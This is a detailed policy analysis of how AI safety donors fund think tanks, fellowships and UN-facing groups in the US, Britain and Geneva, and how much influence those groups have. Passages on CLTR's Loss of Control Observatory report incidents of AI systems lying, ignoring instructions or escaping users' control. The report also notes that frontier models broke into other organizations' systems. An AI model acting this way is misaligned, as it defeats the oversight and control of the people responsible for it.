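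Horizon began with Open Philanthropy's money and help. According to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023), Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for what became the first group of fellows. By October 2023, fellows worked in the offices of the three senators leading on AI legislation under Majority Leader Chuck Schumer. Others had worked at the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security. One fellow at the Senate Commerce Committee had already moved into a full-time job there. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder, told Politico he hoped such programs would one day be unnecessary. He said government offices needed their own permanent experts, partly so that corporate lobbyists couldn't overpower them.

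Some grants fund work on public opinion. The AI Policy Institute, which got more from SFF in 2025 than any other Washington-facing group, is known for its polls of American voters. A poll can show a politician that a safety bill would be popular, which an expert report can't do. Open Philanthropy gave the Center for Responsible Innovation $3 million over two years in general support for its work, which includes promoting AI issues, policy research and education.

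The funders also want support from both parties. Berger and Oehlsen call it crucial "given the structure of U.S. government policymaking", since one party may repeal a law that the other passed alone. The opposition is also spending heavily. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* describes $100 million super PACs, which are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, and names the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as backers of the main network.

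### From a grant to a proposal

RAND's work in 2023 shows how a grant can connect to policy and how hard it is to tell what the grant caused. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million in April to research risks from advanced AI and another $10 million in May for biosecurity. RAND's CEO, Jason Matheny, could decide how to spend both grants.

On 19 April, Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher who had worked with Matheny in the White House, emailed people in the Omidyar Network, another philanthropic group, a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties and that it was not a RAND report. In September he testified to a Senate subcommittee about AI and biological weapons. Senator Mitt Romney said testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Matheny recommended licensing to the House Science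 Committee and in the *Washington Post*. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley included licensing in their framework for an AI law, but Congress did not pass it.

Politico presented this sequence as evidence of the funder's influence. But Alstott's plan had reached those 40 staff members by the middle of the month RAND got the AI grant, so he had probably written it before the money could pay for anything. The grant more likely strengthened people who already favored licensing. RAND's spokesman said the money did not affect its recommendations. RAND also published a study that found current language models did not substantially raise the risk of a biological attack, which didn't help the case for urgent regulation. Berger and Oehlsen cite the study as proof that they fund people who disagree with them.

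### The charge of undue influence

In the 2023 Politico investigation, Deborah Raji of Berkeley and Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University said that Open Philanthropy's network was drawing Congress toward speculative disasters and away from present harms such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. Raji added that licensing would entrench the largest AI companies. Open Philanthropy had ties to two of them. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, and Muehlhauser sat on Anthropic's board. Ethics specialists also objected to congressional fellows working on issues in which their backers have an interest.

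Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, answered that many grantees did not share the funder's concern about catastrophe, and that the funder had played no active role in choosing, training or placing fellows. He denied that money motivated the funder or its grantees. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into philanthropy. Zwetsloot said that Horizon did not pursue particular policies or send fellows to particular offices.

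Levine argued that licensing would burden OpenAI and Anthropic and spare start-ups, because only the most powerful models would need a license. This is true for start-ups that never build such a model, but one that wanted to compete with the leaders would face a new cost that the leaders could more easily afford, so Raji has a point too. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had publicly opposed licensing in June 2023, which also weakens the theory that the funder was doing its companies a favor.

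The disclosure complaint was harder to answer. An office that accepted a Horizon fellow might not know who had paid for the program, and Zwetsloot did not tell Politico how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. Both organizations denied screening applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk. However, in a 2022 document that Politico found, Open Philanthropy said it would consider candidates who shared its interest in catastrophic risks. The document shows what kind of applicant the funder had in mind, but not that there was a test of belief, since Open Philanthropy also wrote that the program valued ideological diversity.

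Lazzaro, who criticized the fellowships, reported that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022. CSET's founding grant came to $11 million a year. The corporate figure covers every issue the companies lobbied on, but the comparison suggests that the funder gained influence more by supplying expertise that Congress lacked than by outspending anyone.

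In 2023, critics said that the network might protect the AI industry from regulation that mattered. Since 2025, most critics have complained instead that it harms the industry. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", which he described as a $1 billion plot by billionaires including Moskovitz, according to Fortune (2025).

In September 2026 the administration joined the attack. Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*, reported that it was casting effective altruists as the enemy. Effective altruism, a movement influential among AI safety donors, tries to find the most useful ways to give. Yáñez-Richards (2026), in *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA*, described a White House memo, first reported by Axios, that called the movement "globalist" and sectarian. In October, The Stanford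 Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* alleged that a network of donors and nonprofits had planned a campaign for a government-imposed slowdown. The student paper's evidence includes shared donors, past jobs and political contributions, which are real connections in a small field but don't establish that anyone directed a campaign.

Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes a *New York Post* article on a Bull Moose Project report, which puts spending by a donor network centered on Coefficient Giving at $5.9 billion. Coefficient Giving puts its own grants since 2014 at over $5 billion for all causes, and Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that global health has received the largest share of Tuna and Moskovitz's giving. The $5.9 billion therefore probably includes a lot of money for causes like malaria prevention, and is not an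 estimate of spending on AI policy.

Tuna and Moskovitz have dealt with one of the older criticisms, that they stood to profit personally from Anthropic. In early 2025 they moved their stake in the company, worth an estimated $500 million that November, into a nonprofit vehicle, partly to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest", as Tuna told Forbes. Their philanthropy will still have more to give away if Anthropic does well. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, replied to the more recent attacks in Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). He said that people sometimes misinterpret the movement's unusual ideas and that it should explain them better.

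### The 2026 hiring round

Coefficient Giving has responded to Washington's importance by hiring more people there. Its October 2025 job listing, *Policy Advisor/Senior Policy Advisor, AI Governance and Policy*, was for one or two people with a record of changing federal policy and strong relationships in the capital. Those who focused on grants would direct $10–30 million in their first year. The funder did not expect them to register as lobbyists.

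The notice that followed in July 2026, Coefficient Giving's *Multiple roles, U.S. AI Policy and Public Policy*, was for a founding team devoted to US AI policy. Coefficient Giving wanted applicants who were familiar with Washington's AI policy organizations and had real depth in at least one of several areas, such as understanding the technology well enough to explain it to policymakers, finding founders for organizations that don't yet exist, or building "durable cross-partisan support for AI governance that survives changes in power". Each new grantmaker would allocate tens of millions of dollars a year, and sometimes substantially more. The jobs are full-time and in person at the Washington office, and Coefficient Giving offered to help with moving costs.

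## What do the UK organizations do with their grants?

Some of the money Coefficient Giving sends to Britain pays for GovAI's work on Washington, while CLTR mostly advises the British government.

### CLTR's advice to the British government

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) describes itself as a response to a permanent problem of modern government, that ministers and officials put off long-term issues to deal with urgent political ones. From an office among the ministries in Whitehall, it offers them "extra hands" on AI, biological risks and risk management. Angus Mercer, a lawyer, co-founded CLTR after running external affairs at Britain's Department for International Development, according to *Angus Mercer*, a profile by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. Sophie Dannreuther, who was a director by 2021, had been a strategy consultant in the Cabinet Office,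 the department that coordinates the rest of the government.

Staff at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) brief decision-makers, look for flaws in policies, run workshops and help place experts in government, according to its wiki entry on the Effective Altruism Forum. The placements resemble the Horizon fellowships in Washington. By June 2022, CLTR had received over $2.8 million from SFF. Its annual report for that year also lists more than £1 million from a private foundation focused on impact investing and on helping low- and middle-income countries. A fair part of CLTR's early money therefore came from a donor with no special focus on AI.

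In 2021 Mercer and Dannreuther published *Future Proof* with nine other researchers, including the philosopher Toby Ord and GovAI's Markus Anderljung. According to a summary by the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research center that has since closed, *Future Proof* recommends that the government appoint a Chief Risk Officer to lead a "three lines of defence" system. Under this system, the departments that face a risk manage it, a second body oversees them and a third audits both. The paper also recommends opening a national biosecurity center, offering a £3 million prize for technology that identifies new pathogens, and spending more on technical AI safety research.

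The government now does the last of these through the Alignment Project, which funds research on problems such as loss of control, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. But ChatGPT came out between the recommendation and the program, and it led many governments to take AI more seriously, independently of CLTR.

### Checking the claimed policy changes

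Founders Pledge's *Centre for Long-Term Resilience* recommends CLTR to donors and credits it with contributing to changes in three areas of British policy. A government document could confirm each change, but it is much harder to confirm that CLTR contributed.

The first is the Ministry of Defence's AI strategy. Founders Pledge writes that CLTR advised the ministry, that the ministry adopted many of its recommendations, and that the strategy explicitly mentions AI as a potential extreme risk. Readers can check the last claim in the strategy. Longterm Wiki's *Centre for Long-Term Resilience*, a partial copy of the profile, shows that Founders Pledge supports the claim about adopted recommendations with a link to a post on CLTR's own website. CLTR's account of its own success is not strong evidence, because the ministry would probably have received similar advice from others.

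The second is the 2023 Biological Security Strategy, which Founders Pledge says "relied on CLTR's expertise and network". In support, Founders Pledge links to the government's call for evidence and to CLTR's published response to the finished strategy. Anyone can respond to a call for evidence, so taking part in one doesn't show that the government relied on CLTR. Founders Pledge may have had better evidence from private conversations with officials, but it doesn't cite any.

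The third and most specific claim, from Founders Pledge, is that CLTR helped lengthen the time horizon of the National Security Risk Assessment, the government's internal ranking of threats, from two years to five. The assessment is classified, but the government publishes a version called the National Risk Register. The 2023 register estimates the likelihood of accidents and natural hazards over five years and of malicious attacks over two. The longer horizon therefore applies to only some risks, and the exception matters for CLTR's purposes because a terrorist who used AI to make a pathogen would count as a malicious risk.

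Founders Pledge also mentions a new exercise to identify longer-term, chronic risks. The exercise continued through a change of governing party, and the UK government published its *Chronic Risks Analysis* in 2025. The analysis covers slow pressures such as an ageing population, which many people inside and outside government had been raising for years. CLTR may have helped start the exercise, but someone else would probably have done so otherwise.

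### The Founders Pledge evaluation

Founders Pledge's August 2023 profile of CLTR gives three reasons to donate: British policy matters for global risks, CLTR has already influenced that policy, and more money would let it grow from nine people to fifteen by 2025.

Founders Pledge's profile of CLTR contains no scoring method, cost-effectiveness estimate, comparison with other think tanks or stated reservations. Longterm Wiki's summary describes it as a review of CLTR's "counterfactual impact", meaning the difference CLTR made compared with what would have happened anyway, but the profile doesn't include that comparison. Longview, by contrast, gives its donors the best case against each grant in writing. Founders Pledge may have done a fuller analysis in private. The published profile gives reasons for recommending CLTR, but it shouldn't carry much weight as an independent test of whether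 CLTR is effective.

### CLTR's work on AI since 2025

CLTR has recently focused on what the government could do in an AI emergency. In September 2025 it published a report on Britain's preparedness for security incidents involving AI. The report found that the government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis" and that existing safeguards rely heavily on voluntary promises by AI companies, according to Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, a law firm's summary. CLTR had already called for a national AI incident reporting system that would track and investigate safety problems and coordinate the response to serious ones, according to ITPro's *Concern over AI harms prompts calls for UK incident reporting system*.

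It has since begun collecting such incidents itself. Its Loss of Control Observatory searches for transcripts of AI conversations that people post online and gathers reports of AI systems that lie, ignore instructions or escape their users' control. It counted over 300 incidents in July 2026, almost twice as many as in June, according to the OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), whose summary the OECD marks as AI-generated. An earlier study of this kind searched more than 183,000 transcripts from the social network X and found 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026, with the monthly number rising almost fivefold.

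These counts show that such behavior happens outside laboratories, but they are a poor measure of how often it happens. The number can rise because AI systems behave worse, because more people use them for long tasks, or because posting about a misbehaving AI has become popular.

The government's AI Security Institute (AISI) pays for the observatory, so CLTR now takes money from the state it advises. That could make CLTR more reluctant to criticize the government, although it has complained bluntly about missing emergency powers. The public funding also complicates the accounting for donors, because philanthropic grants may be supporting the staff and reputation that helped CLTR win it.

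Both of CLTR's main proposals have reached the political agenda. In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the government was looking at how to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. A month later *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed the lack of mandatory incident reporting and of a "power to stop" among ten gaps in British policy. By then OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had broken into other organizations' systems, which would have pushed any parliament in this direction. CLTR's contribution may have been having a proposal ready, which is also what Open Philanthropy hoped CSET would do in Washington.

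### GovAI's growth

GovAI is much larger than CLTR and less tied to one government. It spent $11.9 million in 2025, almost twice as much as in 2024, according to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). About 60% went on staff and fellows, 20% on offices and equipment (including the one-off cost of fitting out a new London office), and 20% on other running costs. Full-time staff grew from around 30 to 40 during the year, and the research team from 11 to 17.

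The support from Coefficient Giving and SFF estimated above, about $5 million a year, would cover a little over 40% of that spending. If GovAI had spent all of Open Philanthropy's awards dated 2025 in that year, those awards alone would have covered at least half. GovAI also thanks Longview and individual donors.

In April 2025 GovAI moved its UK office from Oxford to King's Cross in London, where it now hosts events and visiting researchers. It calls its British company a "subsidiary", so the parent is presumably registered in another country, most likely the United States. One GovAI board member, Helen Toner, is the interim head of CSET in Washington, and another, Toby Ord, works at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Coefficient Giving has also funded CSET and the Oxford initiative, so some groups listed separately in the funding tables share overseers.

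### Who GovAI advises

Anderljung, GovAI's director of policy and research, was a vice-chair in the drafting of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how companies can meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. He worked on the part about models that pose systemic risks. Other GovAI staff advised the European Commission on which systems the act covers. This work may be GovAI's most direct influence on binding rules, since the act applies to American companies that sell in Europe.

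GovAI also lent two people to the strategic foresight unit of the OECD, a Paris-based organization of mostly wealthy countries, and worked with the OECD on a survey of experts about the thresholds at which AI systems become too dangerous. It lent others to Britain's technology department. It held an event at the 2025 AI summit in Paris and was in contact with the hosts of the 2026 summit in India. The OECD and summit work is multilateral, but the annual report doesn't mention any work with the United Nations.

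Another large part of GovAI's work is not aimed at any one government. Its researchers advise AI companies on their safety frameworks, the policies that set out how much risk a company will accept and how it will stay below that level. They also estimate risks. In one study, Luca Righetti considered a scenario in which AI increased the share of science graduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points and also helped them plan attacks. The yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding about 12,000 expected deaths a year. Six specialists and five superforecasters (people with a strong record in prediction tournaments) gave similar middle estimates, with a lot of uncertainty.

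### Could Britain mediate between the US and China?

GovAI also ran a private roundtable with the British Foreign Policy Group, a London think tank, on Britain's position in AI and its potential to help the United States and China cooperate, a role that would need both countries' consent. GovAI dates the roundtable to 11 September 2025 and mentions 10 to 15 experts, while the British Foreign Policy Group's *Expert roundtable* gives 4 December. They may have held two sessions, or one of them may have the date wrong.

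Two GovAI fellows had prepared research for the discussion. Tiffany Perry studied how Britain could help defuse an AI crisis between the two powers, interviewing experts about what would make talks feasible. Vidya Ramesh studied which kinds of AI partnership Britain should look for. The experts at the discussion, who included people from the Oxford China Policy Lab and the Washington-facing Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, thought that the government needed much more expertise on China and a coherent approach to dealing with it. This suggests that Britain was not yet ready to mediate.

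This work was small and cheap, and neither account suggests that Washington or Beijing had asked for a mediator. But the work shows that a funder interested in US–China coordination could have a reason to fund a London group.

### The expansion to Washington

GovAI's main training program is a three-month fellowship for people starting careers in AI governance. In October 2025 it held the fellowship in Washington for the first time. It also hired two researchers to work on US policy and published studies on American questions, such as how the Department of Labor could measure AI's effects on jobs. Another study found that a hypothetical 100-megawatt data center would cost about the same in the United States and the United Arab Emirates, so lower costs alone probably didn't explain why American companies were going to the Gulf.

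For 2026, GovAI planned a permanent Washington office, a larger summer fellowship there and a part-time policy course for congressional and executive branch staff. Its director, Ben Garfinkel, put "a larger on-the-ground presence in DC" first among the year's themes.

GovAI's annual report gives two numbers of fellows for 2025, 74 in Garfinkel's introduction and 81 in the chapter on training. The larger number fits the rest of the report better. GovAI calls it a 125% increase, which is exactly right if there were 36 fellows in 2024, and calls the roughly 100 fellows planned for 2026 an increase of nearly 25%. From 74, the increase would be 35%. Garfinkel doesn't explain the difference, but he may have left out people who withdrew or hadn't finished.

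About 60% of former GovAI fellows have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after the program. The 2025 fellows went to AISI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the Safe AI Forum and the Foundation for American Innovation in Washington. Another former GovAI researcher joined CLTR. A grant to GovAI therefore trains staff for nearly every kind of organization in the funding tables.

A general support grant to GovAI funds all of this work. Someone who thinks that only the US government can control AI companies could fund GovAI for its Washington work, someone who trusts European regulation could fund it for its work on the Code of Practice, and a third donor might only care about company safety policies. All three grants would go to the same office in King's Cross, so GovAI's location is weak evidence of what its funders believe about international coordination. CLTR's location is better evidence,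 because Whitehall is its main audience. Even so, CLTR hopes that other countries will copy Britain, which it sees as a "policy test-bed and trendsetter" and an "international convener".

### The case for Britain

Founders Pledge made the case for Britain in the same 2023 profile. Britain has a permanent seat on the UN Security Council, a close alliance with the United States and one of the world's largest economies. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all have offices in London. The prime minister had also just announced, after talking to the US president, that Britain would host a summit that autumn on the most serious risks of AI.

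The summit took place at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It was the first major meeting of governments about the most advanced AI systems, and it produced a joint declaration that the United States and China signed. Britain used it to announce its AI Safety Institute, the first state body of its kind, which later became AISI. Founders Pledge, writing before the summit, cited it as evidence of British influence and did not claim that CLTR had caused it.

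AISI tests powerful AI models, often before companies release them. *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026) reports that AISI was the only body outside the United States to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models. It also credits Britain with bringing together over 100 experts to write the International AI Safety Report, with an advisory panel that more than 30 governments nominated. Researchers from GovAI and CLTR have contributed to that report. Cavanaugh was a summer fellow at GovAI when he wrote this, so he isn't a neutral judge of British AI policy, but AISI's early access is a matter of fact, and few other countries could have arranged it.

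### Did funded groups staff the institute?

Some of AISI's people came from these organizations. GovAI reports that former fellows and visiting researchers joined AISI in 2025. Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, co-wrote *Future Proof* with Mercer, Dannreuther and Anderljung. Dannreuther moved the other way, from the Cabinet Office to CLTR, and Anderljung spent time at the Cabinet Office on secondment from GovAI.

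GovAI doesn't publish the number of former fellows at AISI, so the share of the institute's staff who came through donor-funded programs is unknown. The evidence supports the claim that these grants helped create a group of people the government could hire when it suddenly wanted an AI institute. Open Philanthropy wanted the same result from its training grants in Washington. This may be easier to achieve in Britain, where the government is smaller and a single well-placed adviser can matter more.

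### The objection: few developers and no frontier AI law

Britain's weakness is that it controls little of the industry it wants to make safe. Cavanaugh and Singer accept that a few companies in the United States and China do most of the advanced development, and that it is unclear on what terms Britain will get access to the results. DeepMind is an exception, but Google owns it. Narayan made the same point when he called control over the technology Britain depends on a question of "democratic power".

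AISI's access to models also depends on the companies' goodwill. The Commons committee's report, published on 18 November 2026, found that Britain lacked legal powers to demand access to models or to require evidence of safety before release. The government has preferred what it calls a context-based approach, in which existing regulators deal with AI in their own fields. GovAI's researchers proposed a new regulator for advanced AI in 2025. For 2026, GovAI planned to help companies comply with new laws in California, New York and the European Union, but Britain had no comparable law.

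The government has been moving slowly toward one. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, objected that Narayan's October pledges contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She also noted that incident reporting might apply only to the victims, such as operators of essential services. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government that claims global leadership while struggling to agree on how far its rules should go.

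That month the government also tabled a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then before the House of Lords. The journalist Elle Smith (2026) reported in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the clause would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. The committee still listed access to models as a gap in November, so the clause had not become law by then.

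If Parliament passes the bill, a grant to a British group could influence how a government uses legal powers over American developers, which would strengthen the case for funding British groups. Enforcement would still be difficult. Britain could penalize a company's London office or its British sales, but most training happens in data centers abroad, and a company might withhold a model from Britain rather than let officials inspect it.

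Britain's ability to bring people together doesn't depend on any of this. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of the largest economies, to discuss AI in 2027, according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026). At the invitation of King Charles III, the major AI companies came to Britain in December 2026, for the second time in three months, for the launch of principles on responsible development, according to Associated Press' *King Charles III and Tech Leaders Unveil Principles* (2026). The Ditchley Foundation, a private body that hosts international discussions, published the principles but cannot enforce them.

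## What do the Geneva, UN-facing and dialogue groups do with theirs?

The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance uses its grants to teach diplomats about advanced AI and to comment on drafts of UN documents. The Safe AI Forum and the Oxford China Policy Lab help bring Chinese and Western experts together. This work is less directly tied to legislation than advising Congress or Whitehall, so its effects are harder to trace.

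### The Simon Institute

Konrad Seifert and Maxime Stauffer founded the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance in Geneva in 2021. They announced it on the Effective Altruism Forum but wrote its website for international policymakers. According to its profile on Digital Watch, a Geneva site that follows digital policy, the institute first aimed to make the UN system better at reducing global catastrophic risks of any kind. It delivered a UN report on existential risk and rapid technological change, and wrote another with the UN's disaster reduction office on hazards that could escalate. In 2023 it narrowed its work to AI.

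The Simon Institute's early hopes for the UN were modest. *Update on the Simon Institute*, a review of the first year, described the UN as "a source of symbolism with some agenda-setting and policy design power". The founders expected the UN to help them spread concern for future generations among influential people and institutions, which it could do without the power to bind anyone. That case would have appealed much more to a donor who thought ideas were the bottleneck than to one who wanted a treaty within a few years.

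In the same review the institute asked for about $4 million to last until 2025. By July 2022 it had received $820,000 from the FTX Future Fund for work with the UN system and over $380,000 from SFF, according to EA Forum's *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance*. The Future Fund gave away money from the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX went bankrupt that November and the fund closed. In 2024 Open Philanthropy gave the institute a two-year grant of $1.46 million. SFF recommended $364,000 in 2024 and $400,000 in 2025. These grants total about $3.4 million over five years, less than a third of Open Philanthropy's 2025 grant to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

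The institute has twice relied on one donor for about two-thirds of its recorded funding, first FTX and then Open Philanthropy. Support from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has been steadier. In its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), Main Track evaluators account for $344,000 of the institute's total, and the same track supplied all of its 2025 recommendation. None of the track's named evaluators served in both years. Others stayed anonymous, so the panels may have overlapped, but the similar amounts make it less likely that the institute's support depends on one person's enthusiasm.

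### Teaching the delegations

Each country's delegation to the UN works from a permanent mission, which is in effect an embassy. The institute has run a three-part briefing series on AI governance for the missions in Geneva and training courses for those in New York, in English and French. It has also given diplomats live demonstrations of what current AI systems can do. Other briefings covered compute governance and benefit-sharing, which means spreading the gains from AI to countries that don't build it. The institute also advises some officials privately on their own subjects.

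A small country's mission may have only a few diplomats to cover every subject the UN discusses, and probably none of them specializes in AI. A course that would matter little in Washington could give such a delegation most of what it knows about advanced AI, and its country has the same single vote in the General Assembly as a large one. The courses in French probably help delegations from French-speaking Africa, which few groups that specialize in catastrophic AI risk try to reach.

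The weakness of this training is that a Geneva diplomat attends a few sessions and moves to another posting after three or four years, so the institute has to teach the replacement from the beginning. A Horizon fellow, by contrast, works in a congressional office for months and may then take a permanent job there. Digital Watch lists the institute as a member, and its profile of the institute is probably based on what the institute told it. The profile is a reasonable record of which courses took place, but not of what delegates did differently afterwards.

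### How the UN set up its AI panel and Dialogue

Since 2024 the institute has concentrated on two new UN bodies, a scientific panel and a regular dialogue between governments. The Secretary-General's office proposed an advisory body on AI in 2020, and the UN set one up in 2023. AEI's *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* (2025) recounts that this High-level Advisory Body recommended the panel and the dialogue in September 2024. That month UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology within the Pact for the Future, and committed in it to creating both bodies.

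They still had to agree on who would sit on the panel, who would choose them and what the Dialogue could discuss. The UN consulted outside groups on 18 February 2025. B Cavello of Aspen Digital, an American nonprofit program, spoke at the consultation and published the remarks in *Making the Most of the Global Digital Compact* (2025). The diplomats running the negotiation circulated a first text, known as a zero draft, on 19 March, and two revisions had followed by June. The General Assembly adopted the final text, resolution A/RES/79/325, without a vote on 26 August 2025.

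The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members and must write an annual report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The resolution requires the report to be "non-prescriptive", so the panel may describe a danger but not tell governments what to do about it. United Nations University (2025) notes that commentators often compare the panel to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC).

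The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting for governments, companies, researchers and civil society. Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* quotes its mandate, which is to discuss cooperation and share good practices so that AI can serve the UN's Sustainable Development Goals for 2030 and help close digital divides. The quoted mandate has little to do with preventing catastrophes, which is why some funders support AI governance. Member states also limited both bodies to non-military uses of AI, so the Dialogue can't take up autonomous weapons or AI in nuclear command.

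The consensus ended in February 2026, when the General Assembly appointed the 40 experts by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed. Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a first report before July, according to Digital Watch's *Why science metters in global AI governance*. The panel produced a preliminary report.

### Following one proposal into the text

The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance published advice at several stages of this process, so its recommendations can be compared with what the UN adopted. Its first contribution was *The Global Digital Compact and Foundation Models*, a submission that probably dates from the first half of 2023. After holding three workshops on preparing the UN for the future, reading other groups' submissions and consulting diplomats and others, the institute recommended that the Compact focus on AI governance, particularly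 of foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products like ChatGPT. It argued that nobody could yet reliably align these systems with human values, and that doing so would require more money for interpretability research, which studies what happens inside them.

The Compact includes a substantial part on AI governance, so that request matches the outcome. The emphasis on foundation models matches it much less well, because the mandates of the panel and the Dialogue cover non-military AI in general. Even the match is weak evidence of the institute's influence, because ChatGPT had just made AI hard for the UN to leave out of an agreement on digital technology. The High-level Advisory Body was also about to make the case with far more authority than a small institute.

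Diplomats circulated the Compact's zero draft in spring 2024, and the institute sent a seven-page response. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *Release of UN's draft related to the governance of AI*, summarized the response and warmly recommended it. The institute sorted the draft's AI proposals into those creating four new entities or mechanisms and those strengthening existing ones. The scientific panel and the Dialogue were already in the draft, so the response can't have originated them, though it could have influenced their details.

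The institute's best opportunity came in 2025, when diplomats were negotiating the details of the two bodies. It published a report on how to structure them and ran workshops for the negotiators. Morse, Trager and Lall's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) also offered a design, based on lessons from nuclear proliferation, civil aviation and climate change. Robert Trager directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which SFF and Open Philanthropy also fund. Digital rights groups had other priorities. Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) praised improvements in the first revision but warned in June that the bodies might fail to protect human rights or work transparently.

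The institute's influence is hard to trace further because UN drafts do not record who suggested a phrase and the institute gives much of its advice in private. Ash Carter's part in the Nunn-Lugar Act is easier to establish because he helped write the bill. A funder could learn more in Geneva by asking the delegates who attended the workshops which proposals they took into the negotiation. Open Philanthropy may have asked diplomats about the institute's earlier work before making its 2024 grant, but its short public entry gives no reasons for the grant.

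### The Geneva meeting

The Dialogue first met on 6 and 7 July 2026 at the Palexpo convention center in Geneva. Its co-chairs were the diplomats Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, according to the United Nations (2026). More than 170 countries sent representatives, and over 4,200 people took part, according to *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026) by the EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service. By comparison, 28 countries and the EU signed the declaration at Bletchley Park in 2023.

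The program in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gives the scientific panel an hour to present its report after the opening ceremony, then gives government representatives two hours to speak under the title "Harnessing the benefits of AI for all through inclusive and interoperable approaches". The afternoon sessions cover AI's social and economic effects and the gaps between countries. In his opening speech, Guterres warned that AI was moving faster than the world's institutions could respond and that societies were living through an experiment "without a plan, and without consent", according to United Nations in Ukraine's *New Global Dialogue Urges to Shape AI Around People, Rights, and Trust* (2026).

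The panel's report highlighted the concentration of AI in few hands. In *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, McNeil (2026) accused the UN of making this worse with its own plans. Many participants consider unequal access to AI and the power of a few companies at least as urgent as a rogue system, and the Simon Institute has to make its case to delegations with those priorities. Its briefings on benefit-sharing may be a sensible response, because a delegate who came to Geneva to ask for computing power has a reason to attend them.

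Outside groups got access to the organizers quite easily. Right after the Dialogue, the Global Network Initiative, which works on human rights in technology, and an Indian university center held a meeting at the UN's Geneva headquarters. The co-chairs spoke to the Initiative's members there, according to its *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). A small nonprofit would find it much harder to get an hour with the leaders of a Senate committee.

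López had said beforehand that the process should produce tangible outcomes, according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*. The next meeting is due in New York in 2027, and member states will review the whole Compact in the General Assembly session that opens that September. NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) recommends that the Dialogue work over several years toward a Global AI Governance Roadmap, with regional consultations and written submissions for those who can't travel. If member states take up the idea, the institute could comment on the roadmap too.

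### Does UN work achieve anything?

Nothing the UN has produced on AI is binding. The Compact is voluntary, the panel may not prescribe policy, and the Dialogue is a forum for discussion. The United States, which has most of the leading AI developers, voted against the panel's membership. A funder could reasonably conclude that even a well-written UN resolution would not change what OpenAI does next year.

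The usual argument for this work is that it builds legitimacy. Some measures, such as reporting AI incidents across borders, would need cooperation from countries that have no AI industry, and their governments are more likely to cooperate with arrangements they helped to design. *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 1*, from the G20 Interfaith Forum, reports that Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, said at a side event in Geneva that legitimacy grows when more people participate. It also records a regional body's warning that success would depend on what countries did after the meeting. Legitimacy makes it easier to spread a rule that the powerful countries already accept, but it has much less effect on a powerful country that objects.

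The IPCC's history supports both sides. Its first report in 1990 helped prepare the 1992 climate convention, and its later reports gave negotiators a shared account of the science, but emissions kept rising. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* explains a trade-off in the IPCC's design. Governments help choose the IPCC's questions, review its drafts and approve the summaries for policymakers, which makes the findings hard for them to ignore. Too much government involvement can damage a panel's scientific credibility, but if scientists exclude governments entirely, ministers may not read the report.

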